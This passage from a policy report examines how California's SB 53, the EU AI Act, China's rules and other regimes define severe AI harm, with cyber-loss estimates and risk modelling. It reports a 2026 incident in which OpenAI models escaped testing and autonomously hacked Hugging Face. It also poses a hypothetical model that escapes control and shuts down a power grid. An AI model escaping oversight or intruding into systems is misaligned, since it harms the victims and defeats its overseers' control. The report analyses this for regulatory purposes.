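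The Labor Code chapter also lacks the Business and Professions Code chapter's definition of property as "tangible or intangible". A court would probably give the word the same meaning in both chapters, since they came from one bill and share the exclusion for equity. But an employer could argue that destroyed data is not property for whistleblower purposes.

Critics disagree about how hard these protections are to use. LawAI objects that employees who fear 49 deaths have no protection under the catastrophic-risk ground, while New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Luskin thinks the definition is so demanding that the law is "all but unusable for whistleblowers". *More on SB 53* argues almost the opposite, that an employee facing dismissal could make a weak claim about a vague risk and get a court to freeze the dismissal for months.

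Both sides overstate how much the thresholds would matter. An employee has to prove only that she had "reasonable cause to believe" that her information disclosed the danger, not that 51 people would be hurt. LawAI regards that standard as favorable to whistleblowers. But she would still need some basis for thinking that the harm could be that large, and a company could challenge her estimate. To get a temporary order, she would also have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had violated the whistleblower rules, for example by retaliating against her.

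### An intrusion that the law missed

In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the intrusion. Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

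A serious intrusion into another company's systems can fall outside the law's definitions. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without casualties, harm from a catastrophic risk must exceed a billion dollars, at least on the strict reading. Deception is reportable only if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and an intrusion does not necessarily involve either the deception or the increased risk. The July 2025 draft might have covered such an intrusion, because it required developers to report a loss of control that caused any property damage.

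OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The legislature could change the reporting rules without lowering the 50-person or billion-dollar threshold. It could restore property damage to the loss-of-control category, or require reports of unauthorized access by a model even when nobody can yet estimate the harm in dollars.

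## 2025 and 2026: Could an AI-enabled cyberattack cause a billion dollars of damage?

Several cyberattacks run by people have each cost more than a billion dollars. No known attack run by an AI model has come close to that, although such attacks became more common in 2026. Whether a future one would reach SB 53's dollar threshold depends partly on what counts as property damage. Much of the cost of a large cyberattack is lost business, which may not qualify.

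### Past losses above a billion dollars

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events over 30 years that each caused an economic loss of at least $800 million. The largest losses came early in that period, with about 82% of the total dating from 1998 to 2004, according to *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), which used the list to study how often such events occur.

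NotPetya, a self-spreading program, spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company in 2017 and paralyzed businesses around the world. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Six of the biggest victims reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, led by the drug company Merck with $870 million, so most of the White House figure comes from losses elsewhere. NotPetya did more physical harm than most attacks, and Fortune (2017) reported that victims spent weeks replacing damaged hard drives one by one. Lost sales were still a large part of the damage. CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M* gives an early breakdown from Merck of $135 million in lost sales and $175 million in additional costs.

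The most expensive attack on a single American company in recent years hit Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for hospitals and doctors, in February 2024. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, reported a cost of $3.09 billion for the year, made up of $2.2 billion in direct response costs and $867 million in business disruption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*. Even working from its own accounts, UnitedHealth took most of a year to settle these figures. It forecast $1.35 billion to $1.6 billion in April (Constellation Research's *UnitedHealth sees $1.35 billion to $1.6 billion hit in 2024*) and nearly $2.9 billion by October (Healthcare Innovation's *UnitedHealth Bumps Change Hack Cost Estimate to Nearly $2.9B* (2024)). The total excludes hospitals' and doctors' own losses. UnitedHealth also lent them $9.03 billion to keep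 them going, but only loans that aren't repaid count as losses.

The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in late August 2025 shut its British factories for more than a month. Computer Weekly reported that the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit that grades cyber incidents, put the cost to the economy at £1.9 billion, within a modeled range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. That is about $2.5 billion (Hallam 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*). The center counts costs such as lost business at the victim and its suppliers, incident response, and rebuilding computer systems (Infosecurity Magazine, *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*). Lost manufacturing output made up most of the total, and the range reflected uncertainty about how fast production would recover, according to BusinessCloud. The estimate excludes any ransom,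 and ITPro noted that it could rise if the attack had seriously affected the systems that run the factories.

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers worldwide. The failure involved no attack, but it shows how much one mistake in a widely used product can cost. The insurance and monitoring company Parametrix estimated that it directly cost the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, with average losses ranging from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline (Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024)). Parametrix used historical data on cloud services and its own monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses, according to Claims Journal (2024). The total consists of lost revenue and increased expenses (Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*) and includes nothing for destroyed property.

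Johansmeyer's list puts the loss from the same failure at $1.7 billion, less than a third of Parametrix's figure, even though Parametrix counted only the largest American companies. Parametrix estimated that insurers would pay $540 million to $1.08 billion of the loss, while the modeling company CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion, CIO Dive reported.

Some cyberattacks cause losses so close to a billion dollars that whether they cross the threshold depends on the method used to estimate them. Anderson Economic Group put car dealers' losses from a 2024 attack on CDK Global, which supplies their software, at $1.02 billion. An error of 2% could put that total below the threshold.

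### One attack on two readings of the law

People carried out the Change Healthcare attack, so it would not count under SB 53. If a model had done it without meaningful human supervision, and the attack had met every other part of the law's definition, then given its figures, whether it counted would depend on how property damage is defined.

On a broad reading, loss of property includes money that a company has to spend or fails to earn because of an attack. The whole $3.09 billion would then count, about three times the threshold.

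On a narrow reading, only the cost of repairing damaged systems and data would count, plus any ransom. UnitedHealth's yearly figures do not separate repairs from other response costs, but its first-quarter results give a rough guide. Direct response costs were $593 million that quarter. Optum, the part of the group that includes Change Healthcare, bore $363 million of that, or 61%. Much of the rest was probably medical spending, because UnitedHealth had suspended some of its checks on treatment, such as prior authorization, to help providers, and counted the resulting costs as direct response costs (ArcaMax's *Cyberattack could cost UnitedHealth Group up to $1.6B this year*).

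If Optum's share stayed the same all year, its response costs came to about $1.35 billion. Some of that paid for work other than repairs, such as developing alternatives for customers who could not use the system.

| Cost in 2024 | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Optum's direct response, about $1.35 billion | All of it | Repairs only |
| Other direct response, about $0.85 billion | All of it | None |
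| Business disruption, $0.87 billion | All of it | None |
| Total | About $3.1 billion | $0.67 billion if repairs were half of Optum's costs, $1.01 billion if they were three-quarters |

So damage from the same attack could be three times the threshold or a third below it, depending on the reading. The narrow totals are guesses based on one quarter's figures, and a court might choose a reading between the two.

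The choice would matter even more for Jaguar Land Rover. Most of that $2.5 billion loss came from lost output, so less than half of it, and probably much less, could count on a narrow reading. Almost none of the CrowdStrike loss would count on that reading.

In insurance scenarios from a 2019 CyberCube study, business interruption also made up most of the insured costs: 94.4% after widespread data loss from a leading operating system, and 92% after a long outage at a major cloud provider, Carrier Management (2019) reported. For the other costs to reach a billion dollars, the insured loss would have to be about $17.9 billion in the first scenario and $12.5 billion in the second. Even then, some of that billion might be legal or investigation costs that have little to do with damaged property.

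### What AI has done in attacks so far

In reports published in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described criminals or governments using their models for cyberattacks. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of published reports, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which someone has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. It lists 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17.

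AI's role has also changed. The ledger classes 197 of the 289 cases as AI assisting a human, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as AI running the attack on its own. The last two groups together rose from no cases in 2024 to 13 in 2025 and 79 in 2026. These are counts of reports, so some of the increase may come from closer attention. The ledger lists 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed.

The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by models that had escaped OpenAI's testing. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers'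 data. Fortune (2026) called it the first significant autonomous AI hack. Moyo's *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects such attacks to become commonplace.

In October, *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that one criminal had used a group of agents to attack more than 100 companies. *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (Beinsure, 2026), apparently about the same campaign, reported that more than 1,200 websites were attacked and that some successful intrusions cost about $50. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) says the hackers in such campaigns are turning into "AI agent babysitters". If this supervision amounts to meaningful oversight, SB 53 would not count the attacks, however much damage they caused.

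Attacks are also getting faster. David Kennedy, a former National Security Agency hacker, told CNN in November that AI agents had stolen data from an unnamed customer of his and encrypted its entire file system within 14 minutes, and that the company took about four and a half hours to notice (Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*). A faster attack gives defenders less time to limit the damage, but the cost still depends on what the victim does and how well it can recover.

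On October 17, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic推AI安全法案* (2026), drawing on a Politico story, that none of the incidents disclosed that summer appeared to have caused mass deaths or more than a billion dollars of losses. That still seems true in early December. The Hugging Face intrusion was limited, and the October campaign would have had to cost its victims an average of $10 million each to reach a billion dollars. But the public record is a better guide to the number of attacks than to their cost, and victims often don't disclose their losses.

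### What tests of models can and cannot show

Researchers test models' cyber abilities with sets of practical tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these sets: Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programs that pay people to find them. On Cybench, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% later that year. BountyBench was harder, and the best system in the paper's data found 12.5% of the flaws.

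Those scores are more than a year old and understate what current models can do. By 2026 insurers were watching Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, insurers were already concerned that attackers could find flaws before companies fixed them, and reports of unauthorized access to Mythos worried them further. Actuaries at the society suggested that insurers might need to revise their assumptions about how often attacks occur.

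An AI model's test score measures only part of what determines the loss from a cyberattack. The loss also depends on how many companies use the same software and how fast they can recover, so anyone estimating the damage in dollars has to estimate both separately.

### Turning abilities into yearly losses

Most work on the likelihood of a cyber loss is still qualitative, according to *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026). Murray and colleagues tried to put numbers on it by multiplying four quantities:

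yearly loss = number of attacking groups × attacks per group × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Their worked example covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by attackers who get no useful help from AI. It assumes that 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year and that each attempt has a 6.4% chance of success, which gives 128 successful attacks a year. Each successful attack costs the victim about $800,000 on average, made up of some $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The total is about $102 million a year.

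To estimate the effect of AI in this scenario, the team asked nine security experts how each quantity would change if attackers could use a model able to complete certain test tasks. The experts gave a best guess, a low value and a high value each time. Because the full project needed thousands of estimates, the team also had a language model simulate five experts. The team then drew 100,000 random combinations from the simulated experts' estimates to get a range of possible totals.

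| Small-company ransomware | Most likely yearly loss | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Without useful AI | About $102 million (simple multiplication) | |
| With the best AI of late 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| With AI that solves all the test tasks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The ranges are wide because the uncertainties in the quantities multiply. With late-2025 AI, for example, the estimated number of groups runs from about 4 to 58, and the chance of success from 0.4% to 15%. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large, so the upper ends in the table may be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Because models have improved so much since October 2025, the last row is probably the better guide to the present.

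Two of these ranges extend past a billion dollars, but they combine many unrelated attacks over a year, and SB 53's threshold applies to a single incident. Even near the top of the estimates, one such attack costs its victim less than $3 million. At the $0.8 million average, 100 breaches like those in October would cost about $80 million. AI could therefore cause billions of dollars in losses each year without any one attack counting as a catastrophic risk.

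One of the team's nine scenarios could cause a large enough loss in a single event. A government-backed group cuts power to about a million customers of a large American electric utility, aiming to cause billions of dollars in direct losses. According to the simulated experts, the AI of late 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with the most sophisticated parts of such an attack, but a model able to solve all the test tasks probably could. Most of the cost of a blackout would presumably be interrupted business, so the narrow reading of property would matter here too. The attack would also fall outside the definition if people directed it.

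For two scenarios, the model oddly produced a lower expected loss with late-2025 AI than with no AI. The team attributed this partly to the simulated experts, whose responses suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and whose ranges were narrower than the baseline's. This is a reason to distrust small differences between the scenarios.

### Insurers' scenarios for very large events

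Insurers imagine a rare, very large event, then estimate how many customers it would affect and how much each would claim. The results depend heavily on the event they choose. In 2017 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modeling company Cyence described disruptions with average economic losses of $4.6 billion to $121 billion. In 2019 CyberCube estimated that insured losses from cyber catastrophes have a 1% chance of exceeding $14.6 billion in any year (Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019)).

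Economists also model how a disruption spreads. When hospitals or power companies stop working, the industries that depend on them lose output too, and the effect fades as each sector recovers. The American Academy of Actuaries describes a model of this kind that makes the results for different scenarios comparable, which the varied methods of earlier studies had prevented. Henderson and colleagues report that Martin Eling and two colleagues used this approach for six extreme cyberattacks and estimated losses from $0.7 billion to $35 billion, so at least one of the six fell below a billion dollars.

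Johansmeyer argues in War on the Rocks that cyber losses have a natural limit because people can reverse much of the damage. After a hurricane, crews have to clear debris and reach tens of thousands of broken sites, whereas many computers only need their data restored from a copy. Recovery isn't always so easy, as the hard drives ruined by NotPetya show. The argument is also mainly about the largest losses. It gives little reason to think that losses from an attack would stay below a billion dollars, and several attacks have already reached that amount.

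These models mostly predate attacks run by AI. According to CyberCube, insurers in 2026 still saw AI as a way to make familiar attacks more frequent or effective. CyberCube argued that this view would become inadequate as companies came to depend on the same few AI providers (Artemis). An outage or attack at one provider could then interrupt thousands of businesses at once, much as the CrowdStrike update did.

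Extreme cyber losses were about four times as large by 2024 as in 2017, according to the International Monetary Fund. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites that figure and argues that AI will add to this growth, because a shortage of skilled people has been the main limit on the number of attacks. The $50 intrusions in October are consistent with that argument.

### How the odds change with the assumptions

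Cyber losses have a heavy tail: very large events are rare, but much more common than a bell curve would predict. Henderson and colleagues measured this tail using insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They found more than 150 events that had each hit at least two organizations, and ranked them by number of victims as a stand-in for losses. The data fit a power law reasonably well, with each tenfold increase in size making an event about five to seven times rarer.

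They then estimated that an event the size of the 2023 attack on users of MOVEit, a file-transfer product, would occur about once every four years. Johansmeyer's list puts the MOVEit loss at about $1 billion. They estimated that an event 100 times larger would occur about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation was 621 years, so that estimate is little more than a guess. They also could not rule out a lognormal distribution, in which the largest events are rarer still.

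The same kind of curve can show how the chance of a billion-dollar attack depends on the assumptions. Suppose AI models, acting without human supervision, carry out 10 attacks in a year that each cost at least $10 million. This number of attacks is invented, since nobody has published a reliable count. Suppose also that attacks become five times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost. A billion dollars is two tenfold increases above $10 million, so the chance that a given attack costs at least that much is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. The chance that at least one of the 10 does is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%.

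| Each tenfold step makes an attack | 10 attacks a year | 30 attacks a year | 10 attacks, but only a tenth of each loss is property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times rarer | 34% | 71% | 8% |
| 7 times rarer | 19% | 46% | 3% |
| 10 times rarer | 10% | 26% | 1% |

The first two rows use the range that Henderson and colleagues found, and the third uses a thinner tail for comparison. In the last column, an attack must cause $10 billion in total losses to reach a billion dollars of property damage. With the heaviest tail, that requirement cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 34% to 8%, about as much as switching to the thinner tail would. A court's reading of "property" could therefore matter as much as the statistics that insurers argue about.

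The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent. If several exploited the same product, they might succeed or fail together, and a court would have to decide whether they were one incident. It also assumes that attacks by AI follow the same curve as attacks by people, which no one has been able to test. So far AI has mainly increased the number of attacks. Thousands of intrusions into small companies would barely change these odds, because few would cost $10 million, let alone $1 billion. The odds would rise much more if models became able to disrupt a payment network, a power company or a product that thousands of businesses share.

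## 2025 and 2026: Definitions in words and in other units outside the United States

The European Union defines severe AI harm in words, without a death toll or a sum of money, so its regulators don't have to calculate what a cyberattack cost to decide whether the rules apply. China uses numbers for cybersecurity incidents, but mostly counts hours, people and leaked records. Under either approach, events far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties or a billion dollars can count as serious.

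### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers whose models have "systemic risk". Under *Article 3* of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the companies that build products on a model.

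The EU AI Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Unlike California's law, it sets no minimum severity. Its examples are also broader. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, mentions major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

The EU definition uses the words "significant" and "at scale" instead of a numerical threshold. If a model gave one hospital bad advice that killed two patients, the risk would probably not be systemic, but it might be if the model gave a thousand hospitals the same advice. California's single-incident rule would probably treat the deaths at those thousand hospitals as a thousand separate events, whereas the EU definition treats the spread of a harm as a reason to include it.

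### How developers identify systemic risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains most of the detail on applying the definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, independent experts prepared the Code, and the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, published the final version on July 10, 2025. Companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they choose to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

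A company that signs must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The first three items resemble California's listed conduct. But the cyberattack item also covers a model that finds software flaws or writes attack code for human hackers, which California's list leaves out. California has no counterpart to the fourth.

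The company must then look for other systemic risks. It lists possible dangers to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, in areas such as privacy, the environment and the concentration of power. It checks each one against the three parts of the legal definition: whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the market and can spread at scale. To help it decide, the company also considers six other features, including how fast the harm could happen, whether it could set off other harms and how hard it would be to reverse.

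For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios and estimates probability and severity. The Code prescribes no numbers and lets the company give the estimate either as a percentage chance of a range of damage in euros or in words, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact.

The company also sets its own risk tiers. They must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, though the company may add other measures such as risk estimates. For example, one tier might start when a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it may proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin. SB 53 has no such rule, although in both places the company sets the threshold itself.

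The Code gives exact figures for attackers but not for harm. The attackers that companies must plan for include a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals, with several months and up to 1 million euros for the operation.

### Serious incidents

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

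- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough. The other outcomes require no casualties at all, and none depends on a sum of money.

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

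| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model was responsible. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

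The Act's definition does not include the cybersecurity category. The category requires no injury or minimum loss, so for a developer following the Code, it would probably have covered the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which California's reporting rules did not cover. But the Code does not specify how bad a breach must be to count as "serious", and Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting incidents among the questions the Code leaves open.

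The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation of the definition. It is written for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants or running power grids. Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, these providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 2, 10 or 15 days. The guidance expressly excludes general-purpose models, but the definition is the same, so their developers will probably consult it too.

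Under the draft, serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital, as well as psychological illness that interferes with daily life. For environmental harm, the factors are how far the damage extends, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

For property, the Commission did introduce a number. Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. This relative threshold can give odd results. A ruined computer that cost 2,000 euros could qualify, while 30 million euros of damage to a turbine at a power plant that cost 1 billion euros would not, because it is only 3% of the plant's price. The plant's owner could argue, however, that the relevant property is the turbine rather than the whole plant.

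The Commission would limit the fundamental rights part of the definition to breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, although the wording of that part does not include the word "serious". One of the Commission's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

The Act uses a number of countries as a threshold in one place. An unlawful practice that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time can be a "widespread infringement". If it is also a serious incident, Article 73 shortens the deadline for reporting it to two days.

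### Which EU rules apply in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems but not these duties. The high-risk requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

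The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not already in force and not postponed began to apply on August 2, 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Most systems already on the market when those rules start will also stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Some of the providers it covers will then report directly to the AI Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

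### China's framework and its cybersecurity grades

China's main document on AI risk describes the gravest dangers in words. A national standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on September 15, 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the committee China's most influential AI standards body and quote the framework's warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The framework also covers slower social harms, such as changes in people's views on employment and education. The technical document explores ways to grade AI risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI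 Risks*.

China's numerical thresholds are in its rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The rules cover incidents of any origin, including software faults and hardware failures (Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问*), so an attack by an AI model would count. They require the company that runs the affected network to report the incident but place no duty on the model's developer.

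An incident receives one of four grades. The lowest covers all smaller incidents than the top three, whose typical indicators Huld summarizes in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*.

| Measure | Extremely serious | Serious | Relatively serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure stops entirely | Over 6 hours | Over 1 hour | Over 10 minutes |
| Its main functions stop | Over 24 hours | Over 3 hours | Over 30 minutes |
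| People whose daily services are affected | Over 10 million, or over half of a province | Over 1 million, or over half of a city | Over 100,000, or over 30% of a city |
| People whose personal information leaks | Over 100 million | Over 10 million | Over 1 million |
| Direct economic loss | Over 100 million yuan | Over 20 million yuan | Over 5 million yuan |

The loss threshold for the top grade is about $14 million, roughly a seventieth of California's. Deaths are not among these indicators; China grades them under separate rules on industrial accidents.

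Operators of critical infrastructure must report an incident in these three grades within an hour, and most other companies have four hours. Hours of downtime suit such short deadlines because an operator can measure them easily. A company that can't yet assess the cause or impact may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, according to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

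Regulators raised at least one threshold after a 2023 draft of the grading guide, *网络安全事件分级指南*. In the draft, an incident reached the top grade if it affected the work and lives of 30% of a province's people, compared with half in the final version. The draft also gave the top grade to incidents in which hackers posted illegal or harmful content on an official website or major platform, if the content stayed on the home page for six hours, was shared 100,000 times on social media or was viewed a million times.

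Chinese ministries also use different monetary thresholds. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own four-grade scale for data security incidents in the sectors it regulates. In a published version, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件分级*, the top grade starts at a loss of 1 billion yuan, ten times the figure in the cybersecurity rules.

### South Korea, the OECD and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that could significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as energy, health care and hiring. Separately, developers of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must assess and reduce risks. That figure determines which models are subject to these duties, and the law sets no number for the severity of harm.

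The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published definitions that closely match the EU's but have no legal force. An injury or a disruption of critical infrastructure is enough for an "AI incident". A "serious AI incident" requires a graver outcome: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of human rights or other protected legal rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could have caused harm but didn't is an "AI hazard".

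The OECD's highest category is the "AI disaster", a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope with its own resources. Whether an incident qualifies therefore depends on the community's capacity as well as the harm. Four deaths caused by the failure of a small island's only hospital might be a disaster, while an accident that killed 60 people in a large city might not be, because the city could cope.

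The British government's National Risk Register rates the impact of possible emergencies on a five-level scale for several kinds of harm. For deaths, the middle level runs from 41 to 200 and the top level, "catastrophic", starts above 1,000. An event with 51 deaths would meet California's threshold for catastrophe but rank only at the middle level of the British scale. The register is for government planning and imposes no duties on AI companies.

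### One power failure under three systems

In a hypothetical case, a frontier model escapes its operator's control and shuts down the computers that run a regional power grid. Twelve million people lose electricity for 12 hours, and three patients who depend on breathing machines at home die. Nobody else is seriously hurt, no equipment breaks, and businesses lose $900 million in sales.

| | European Union | China | California |
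|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Serious incident | Extremely serious cybersecurity incident | Critical safety incident, but casualties and losses below the severity threshold |
| Deciding fact | A death | 12 million people affected | A death caused by loss of control |
| Who reports | The model's developer | The grid operator | The model's developer |
| Deadline | 10 days under the Code, or 5 if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 1 hour | 15 days |

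In the EU, the deaths matter more than the blackout. The Commission's draft guidance would treat the disruption as serious, but the disruption must also be irreversible to count. The draft's examples include destroyed equipment that is not readily available, records that nobody can restore and a substation that would take years to replace. A blackout that ends with all systems working again doesn't match any of these examples. If nobody had died or been badly hurt, the developer might have had to report only a cybersecurity breach. If a provider can't tell within two days whether the damage is irreversible, it should still send an initial report.

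China would put the incident in its top grade because of the number of people affected, without considering the deaths. The length of the failure would also put it there if the whole control system stopped, because 12 hours is twice the six-hour limit. If only the system's main functions stopped, the length alone would give the second grade. On the industrial accident scale, three deaths reach only the third of the four grades, counting from the top. China also has a scale for blackouts, the 2011 *电力安全事故等级划分标准*, which uses the share of a grid's load or customers that loses power. The top grade for a multi-province regional grid starts at a loss of 30% of its load.

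Three deaths are far below California's threshold. The $900 million in lost sales probably isn't property damage, and it would be too little even if it were. The developer must report the event only because the model escaped control and someone died. If a human attacker had directed the model throughout, the developer probably wouldn't have had to report the event in California, but a developer following the EU Code still would. The severity threshold could have mattered earlier, when the developer assessed its model, because a longer blackout in a cold winter might foreseeably kill more than 50 people.

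### The case for numbers

Numbers make a law more predictable. A company reading SB 53 knows that the threshold is 51 casualties, while the EU definition gives no number. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that terms the AI Act leaves vague or undefined make it confusing to build reporting procedures. Numbers also limit officials' discretion, so a regulator can't call a minor accident catastrophic to punish a company it dislikes or overlook a major one to protect a company it favors. In court, counting casualties should be easier than deciding what "significant" means.

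California's figures are exact, but lawyers can still dispute what counts as one incident, a serious injury or a loss of property. Before an incident, a developer can only compare a forecast with the threshold, and two careful forecasters can easily disagree about whether the harm would reach it.

Numerical thresholds also go out of date. In *云南省大范围停电事件应急工作指引（试行）*, its guidance for a province in southwestern China, the Yunnan Energy Bureau explains that the national blackout grades from 2011 no longer cover every power cut that needs a joint response by officials and companies, because the economy has grown and people expect a more reliable supply. The bureau therefore created a lower category, which starts when the provincial grid loses 3% of its load.

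These problems are worst for monetary thresholds. A grid operator knows within minutes how long its system has been down, and soon afterward how many customers have lost power. UnitedHealth took most of a year to work out what the attack on Change Healthcare had cost it. The case for numerical thresholds is therefore stronger for hours and people than for dollars.

### The case for words

A definition in words can cover harms that are hard to count or price, such as a recruitment system that rejects people because of their ethnicity. It can also adapt as models change, because the Commission can revise its guidance without asking legislators to amend the Act. Developers also don't have to estimate total harm before they act. If tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company doesn't need to decide whether an attack would kill 40 people or 400. According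 to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a company following the Code judges how likely and how severe each risk is, then adds safeguards and repeats the process until every risk is acceptable.

A broad definition can produce too many reports. The Commission acknowledges in its draft guidance that without a filter, authorities could receive reports of incidents that need no action. It therefore read the words on fundamental rights narrowly and added the 5% figure for property. So a definition in words may later gain numbers that officials choose with less public debate than a bill receives.

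Companies also have to wait for guidance on how to apply the Act's vague terms. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by August 2, 2025, but the European Commission published only a draft, on September 26, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

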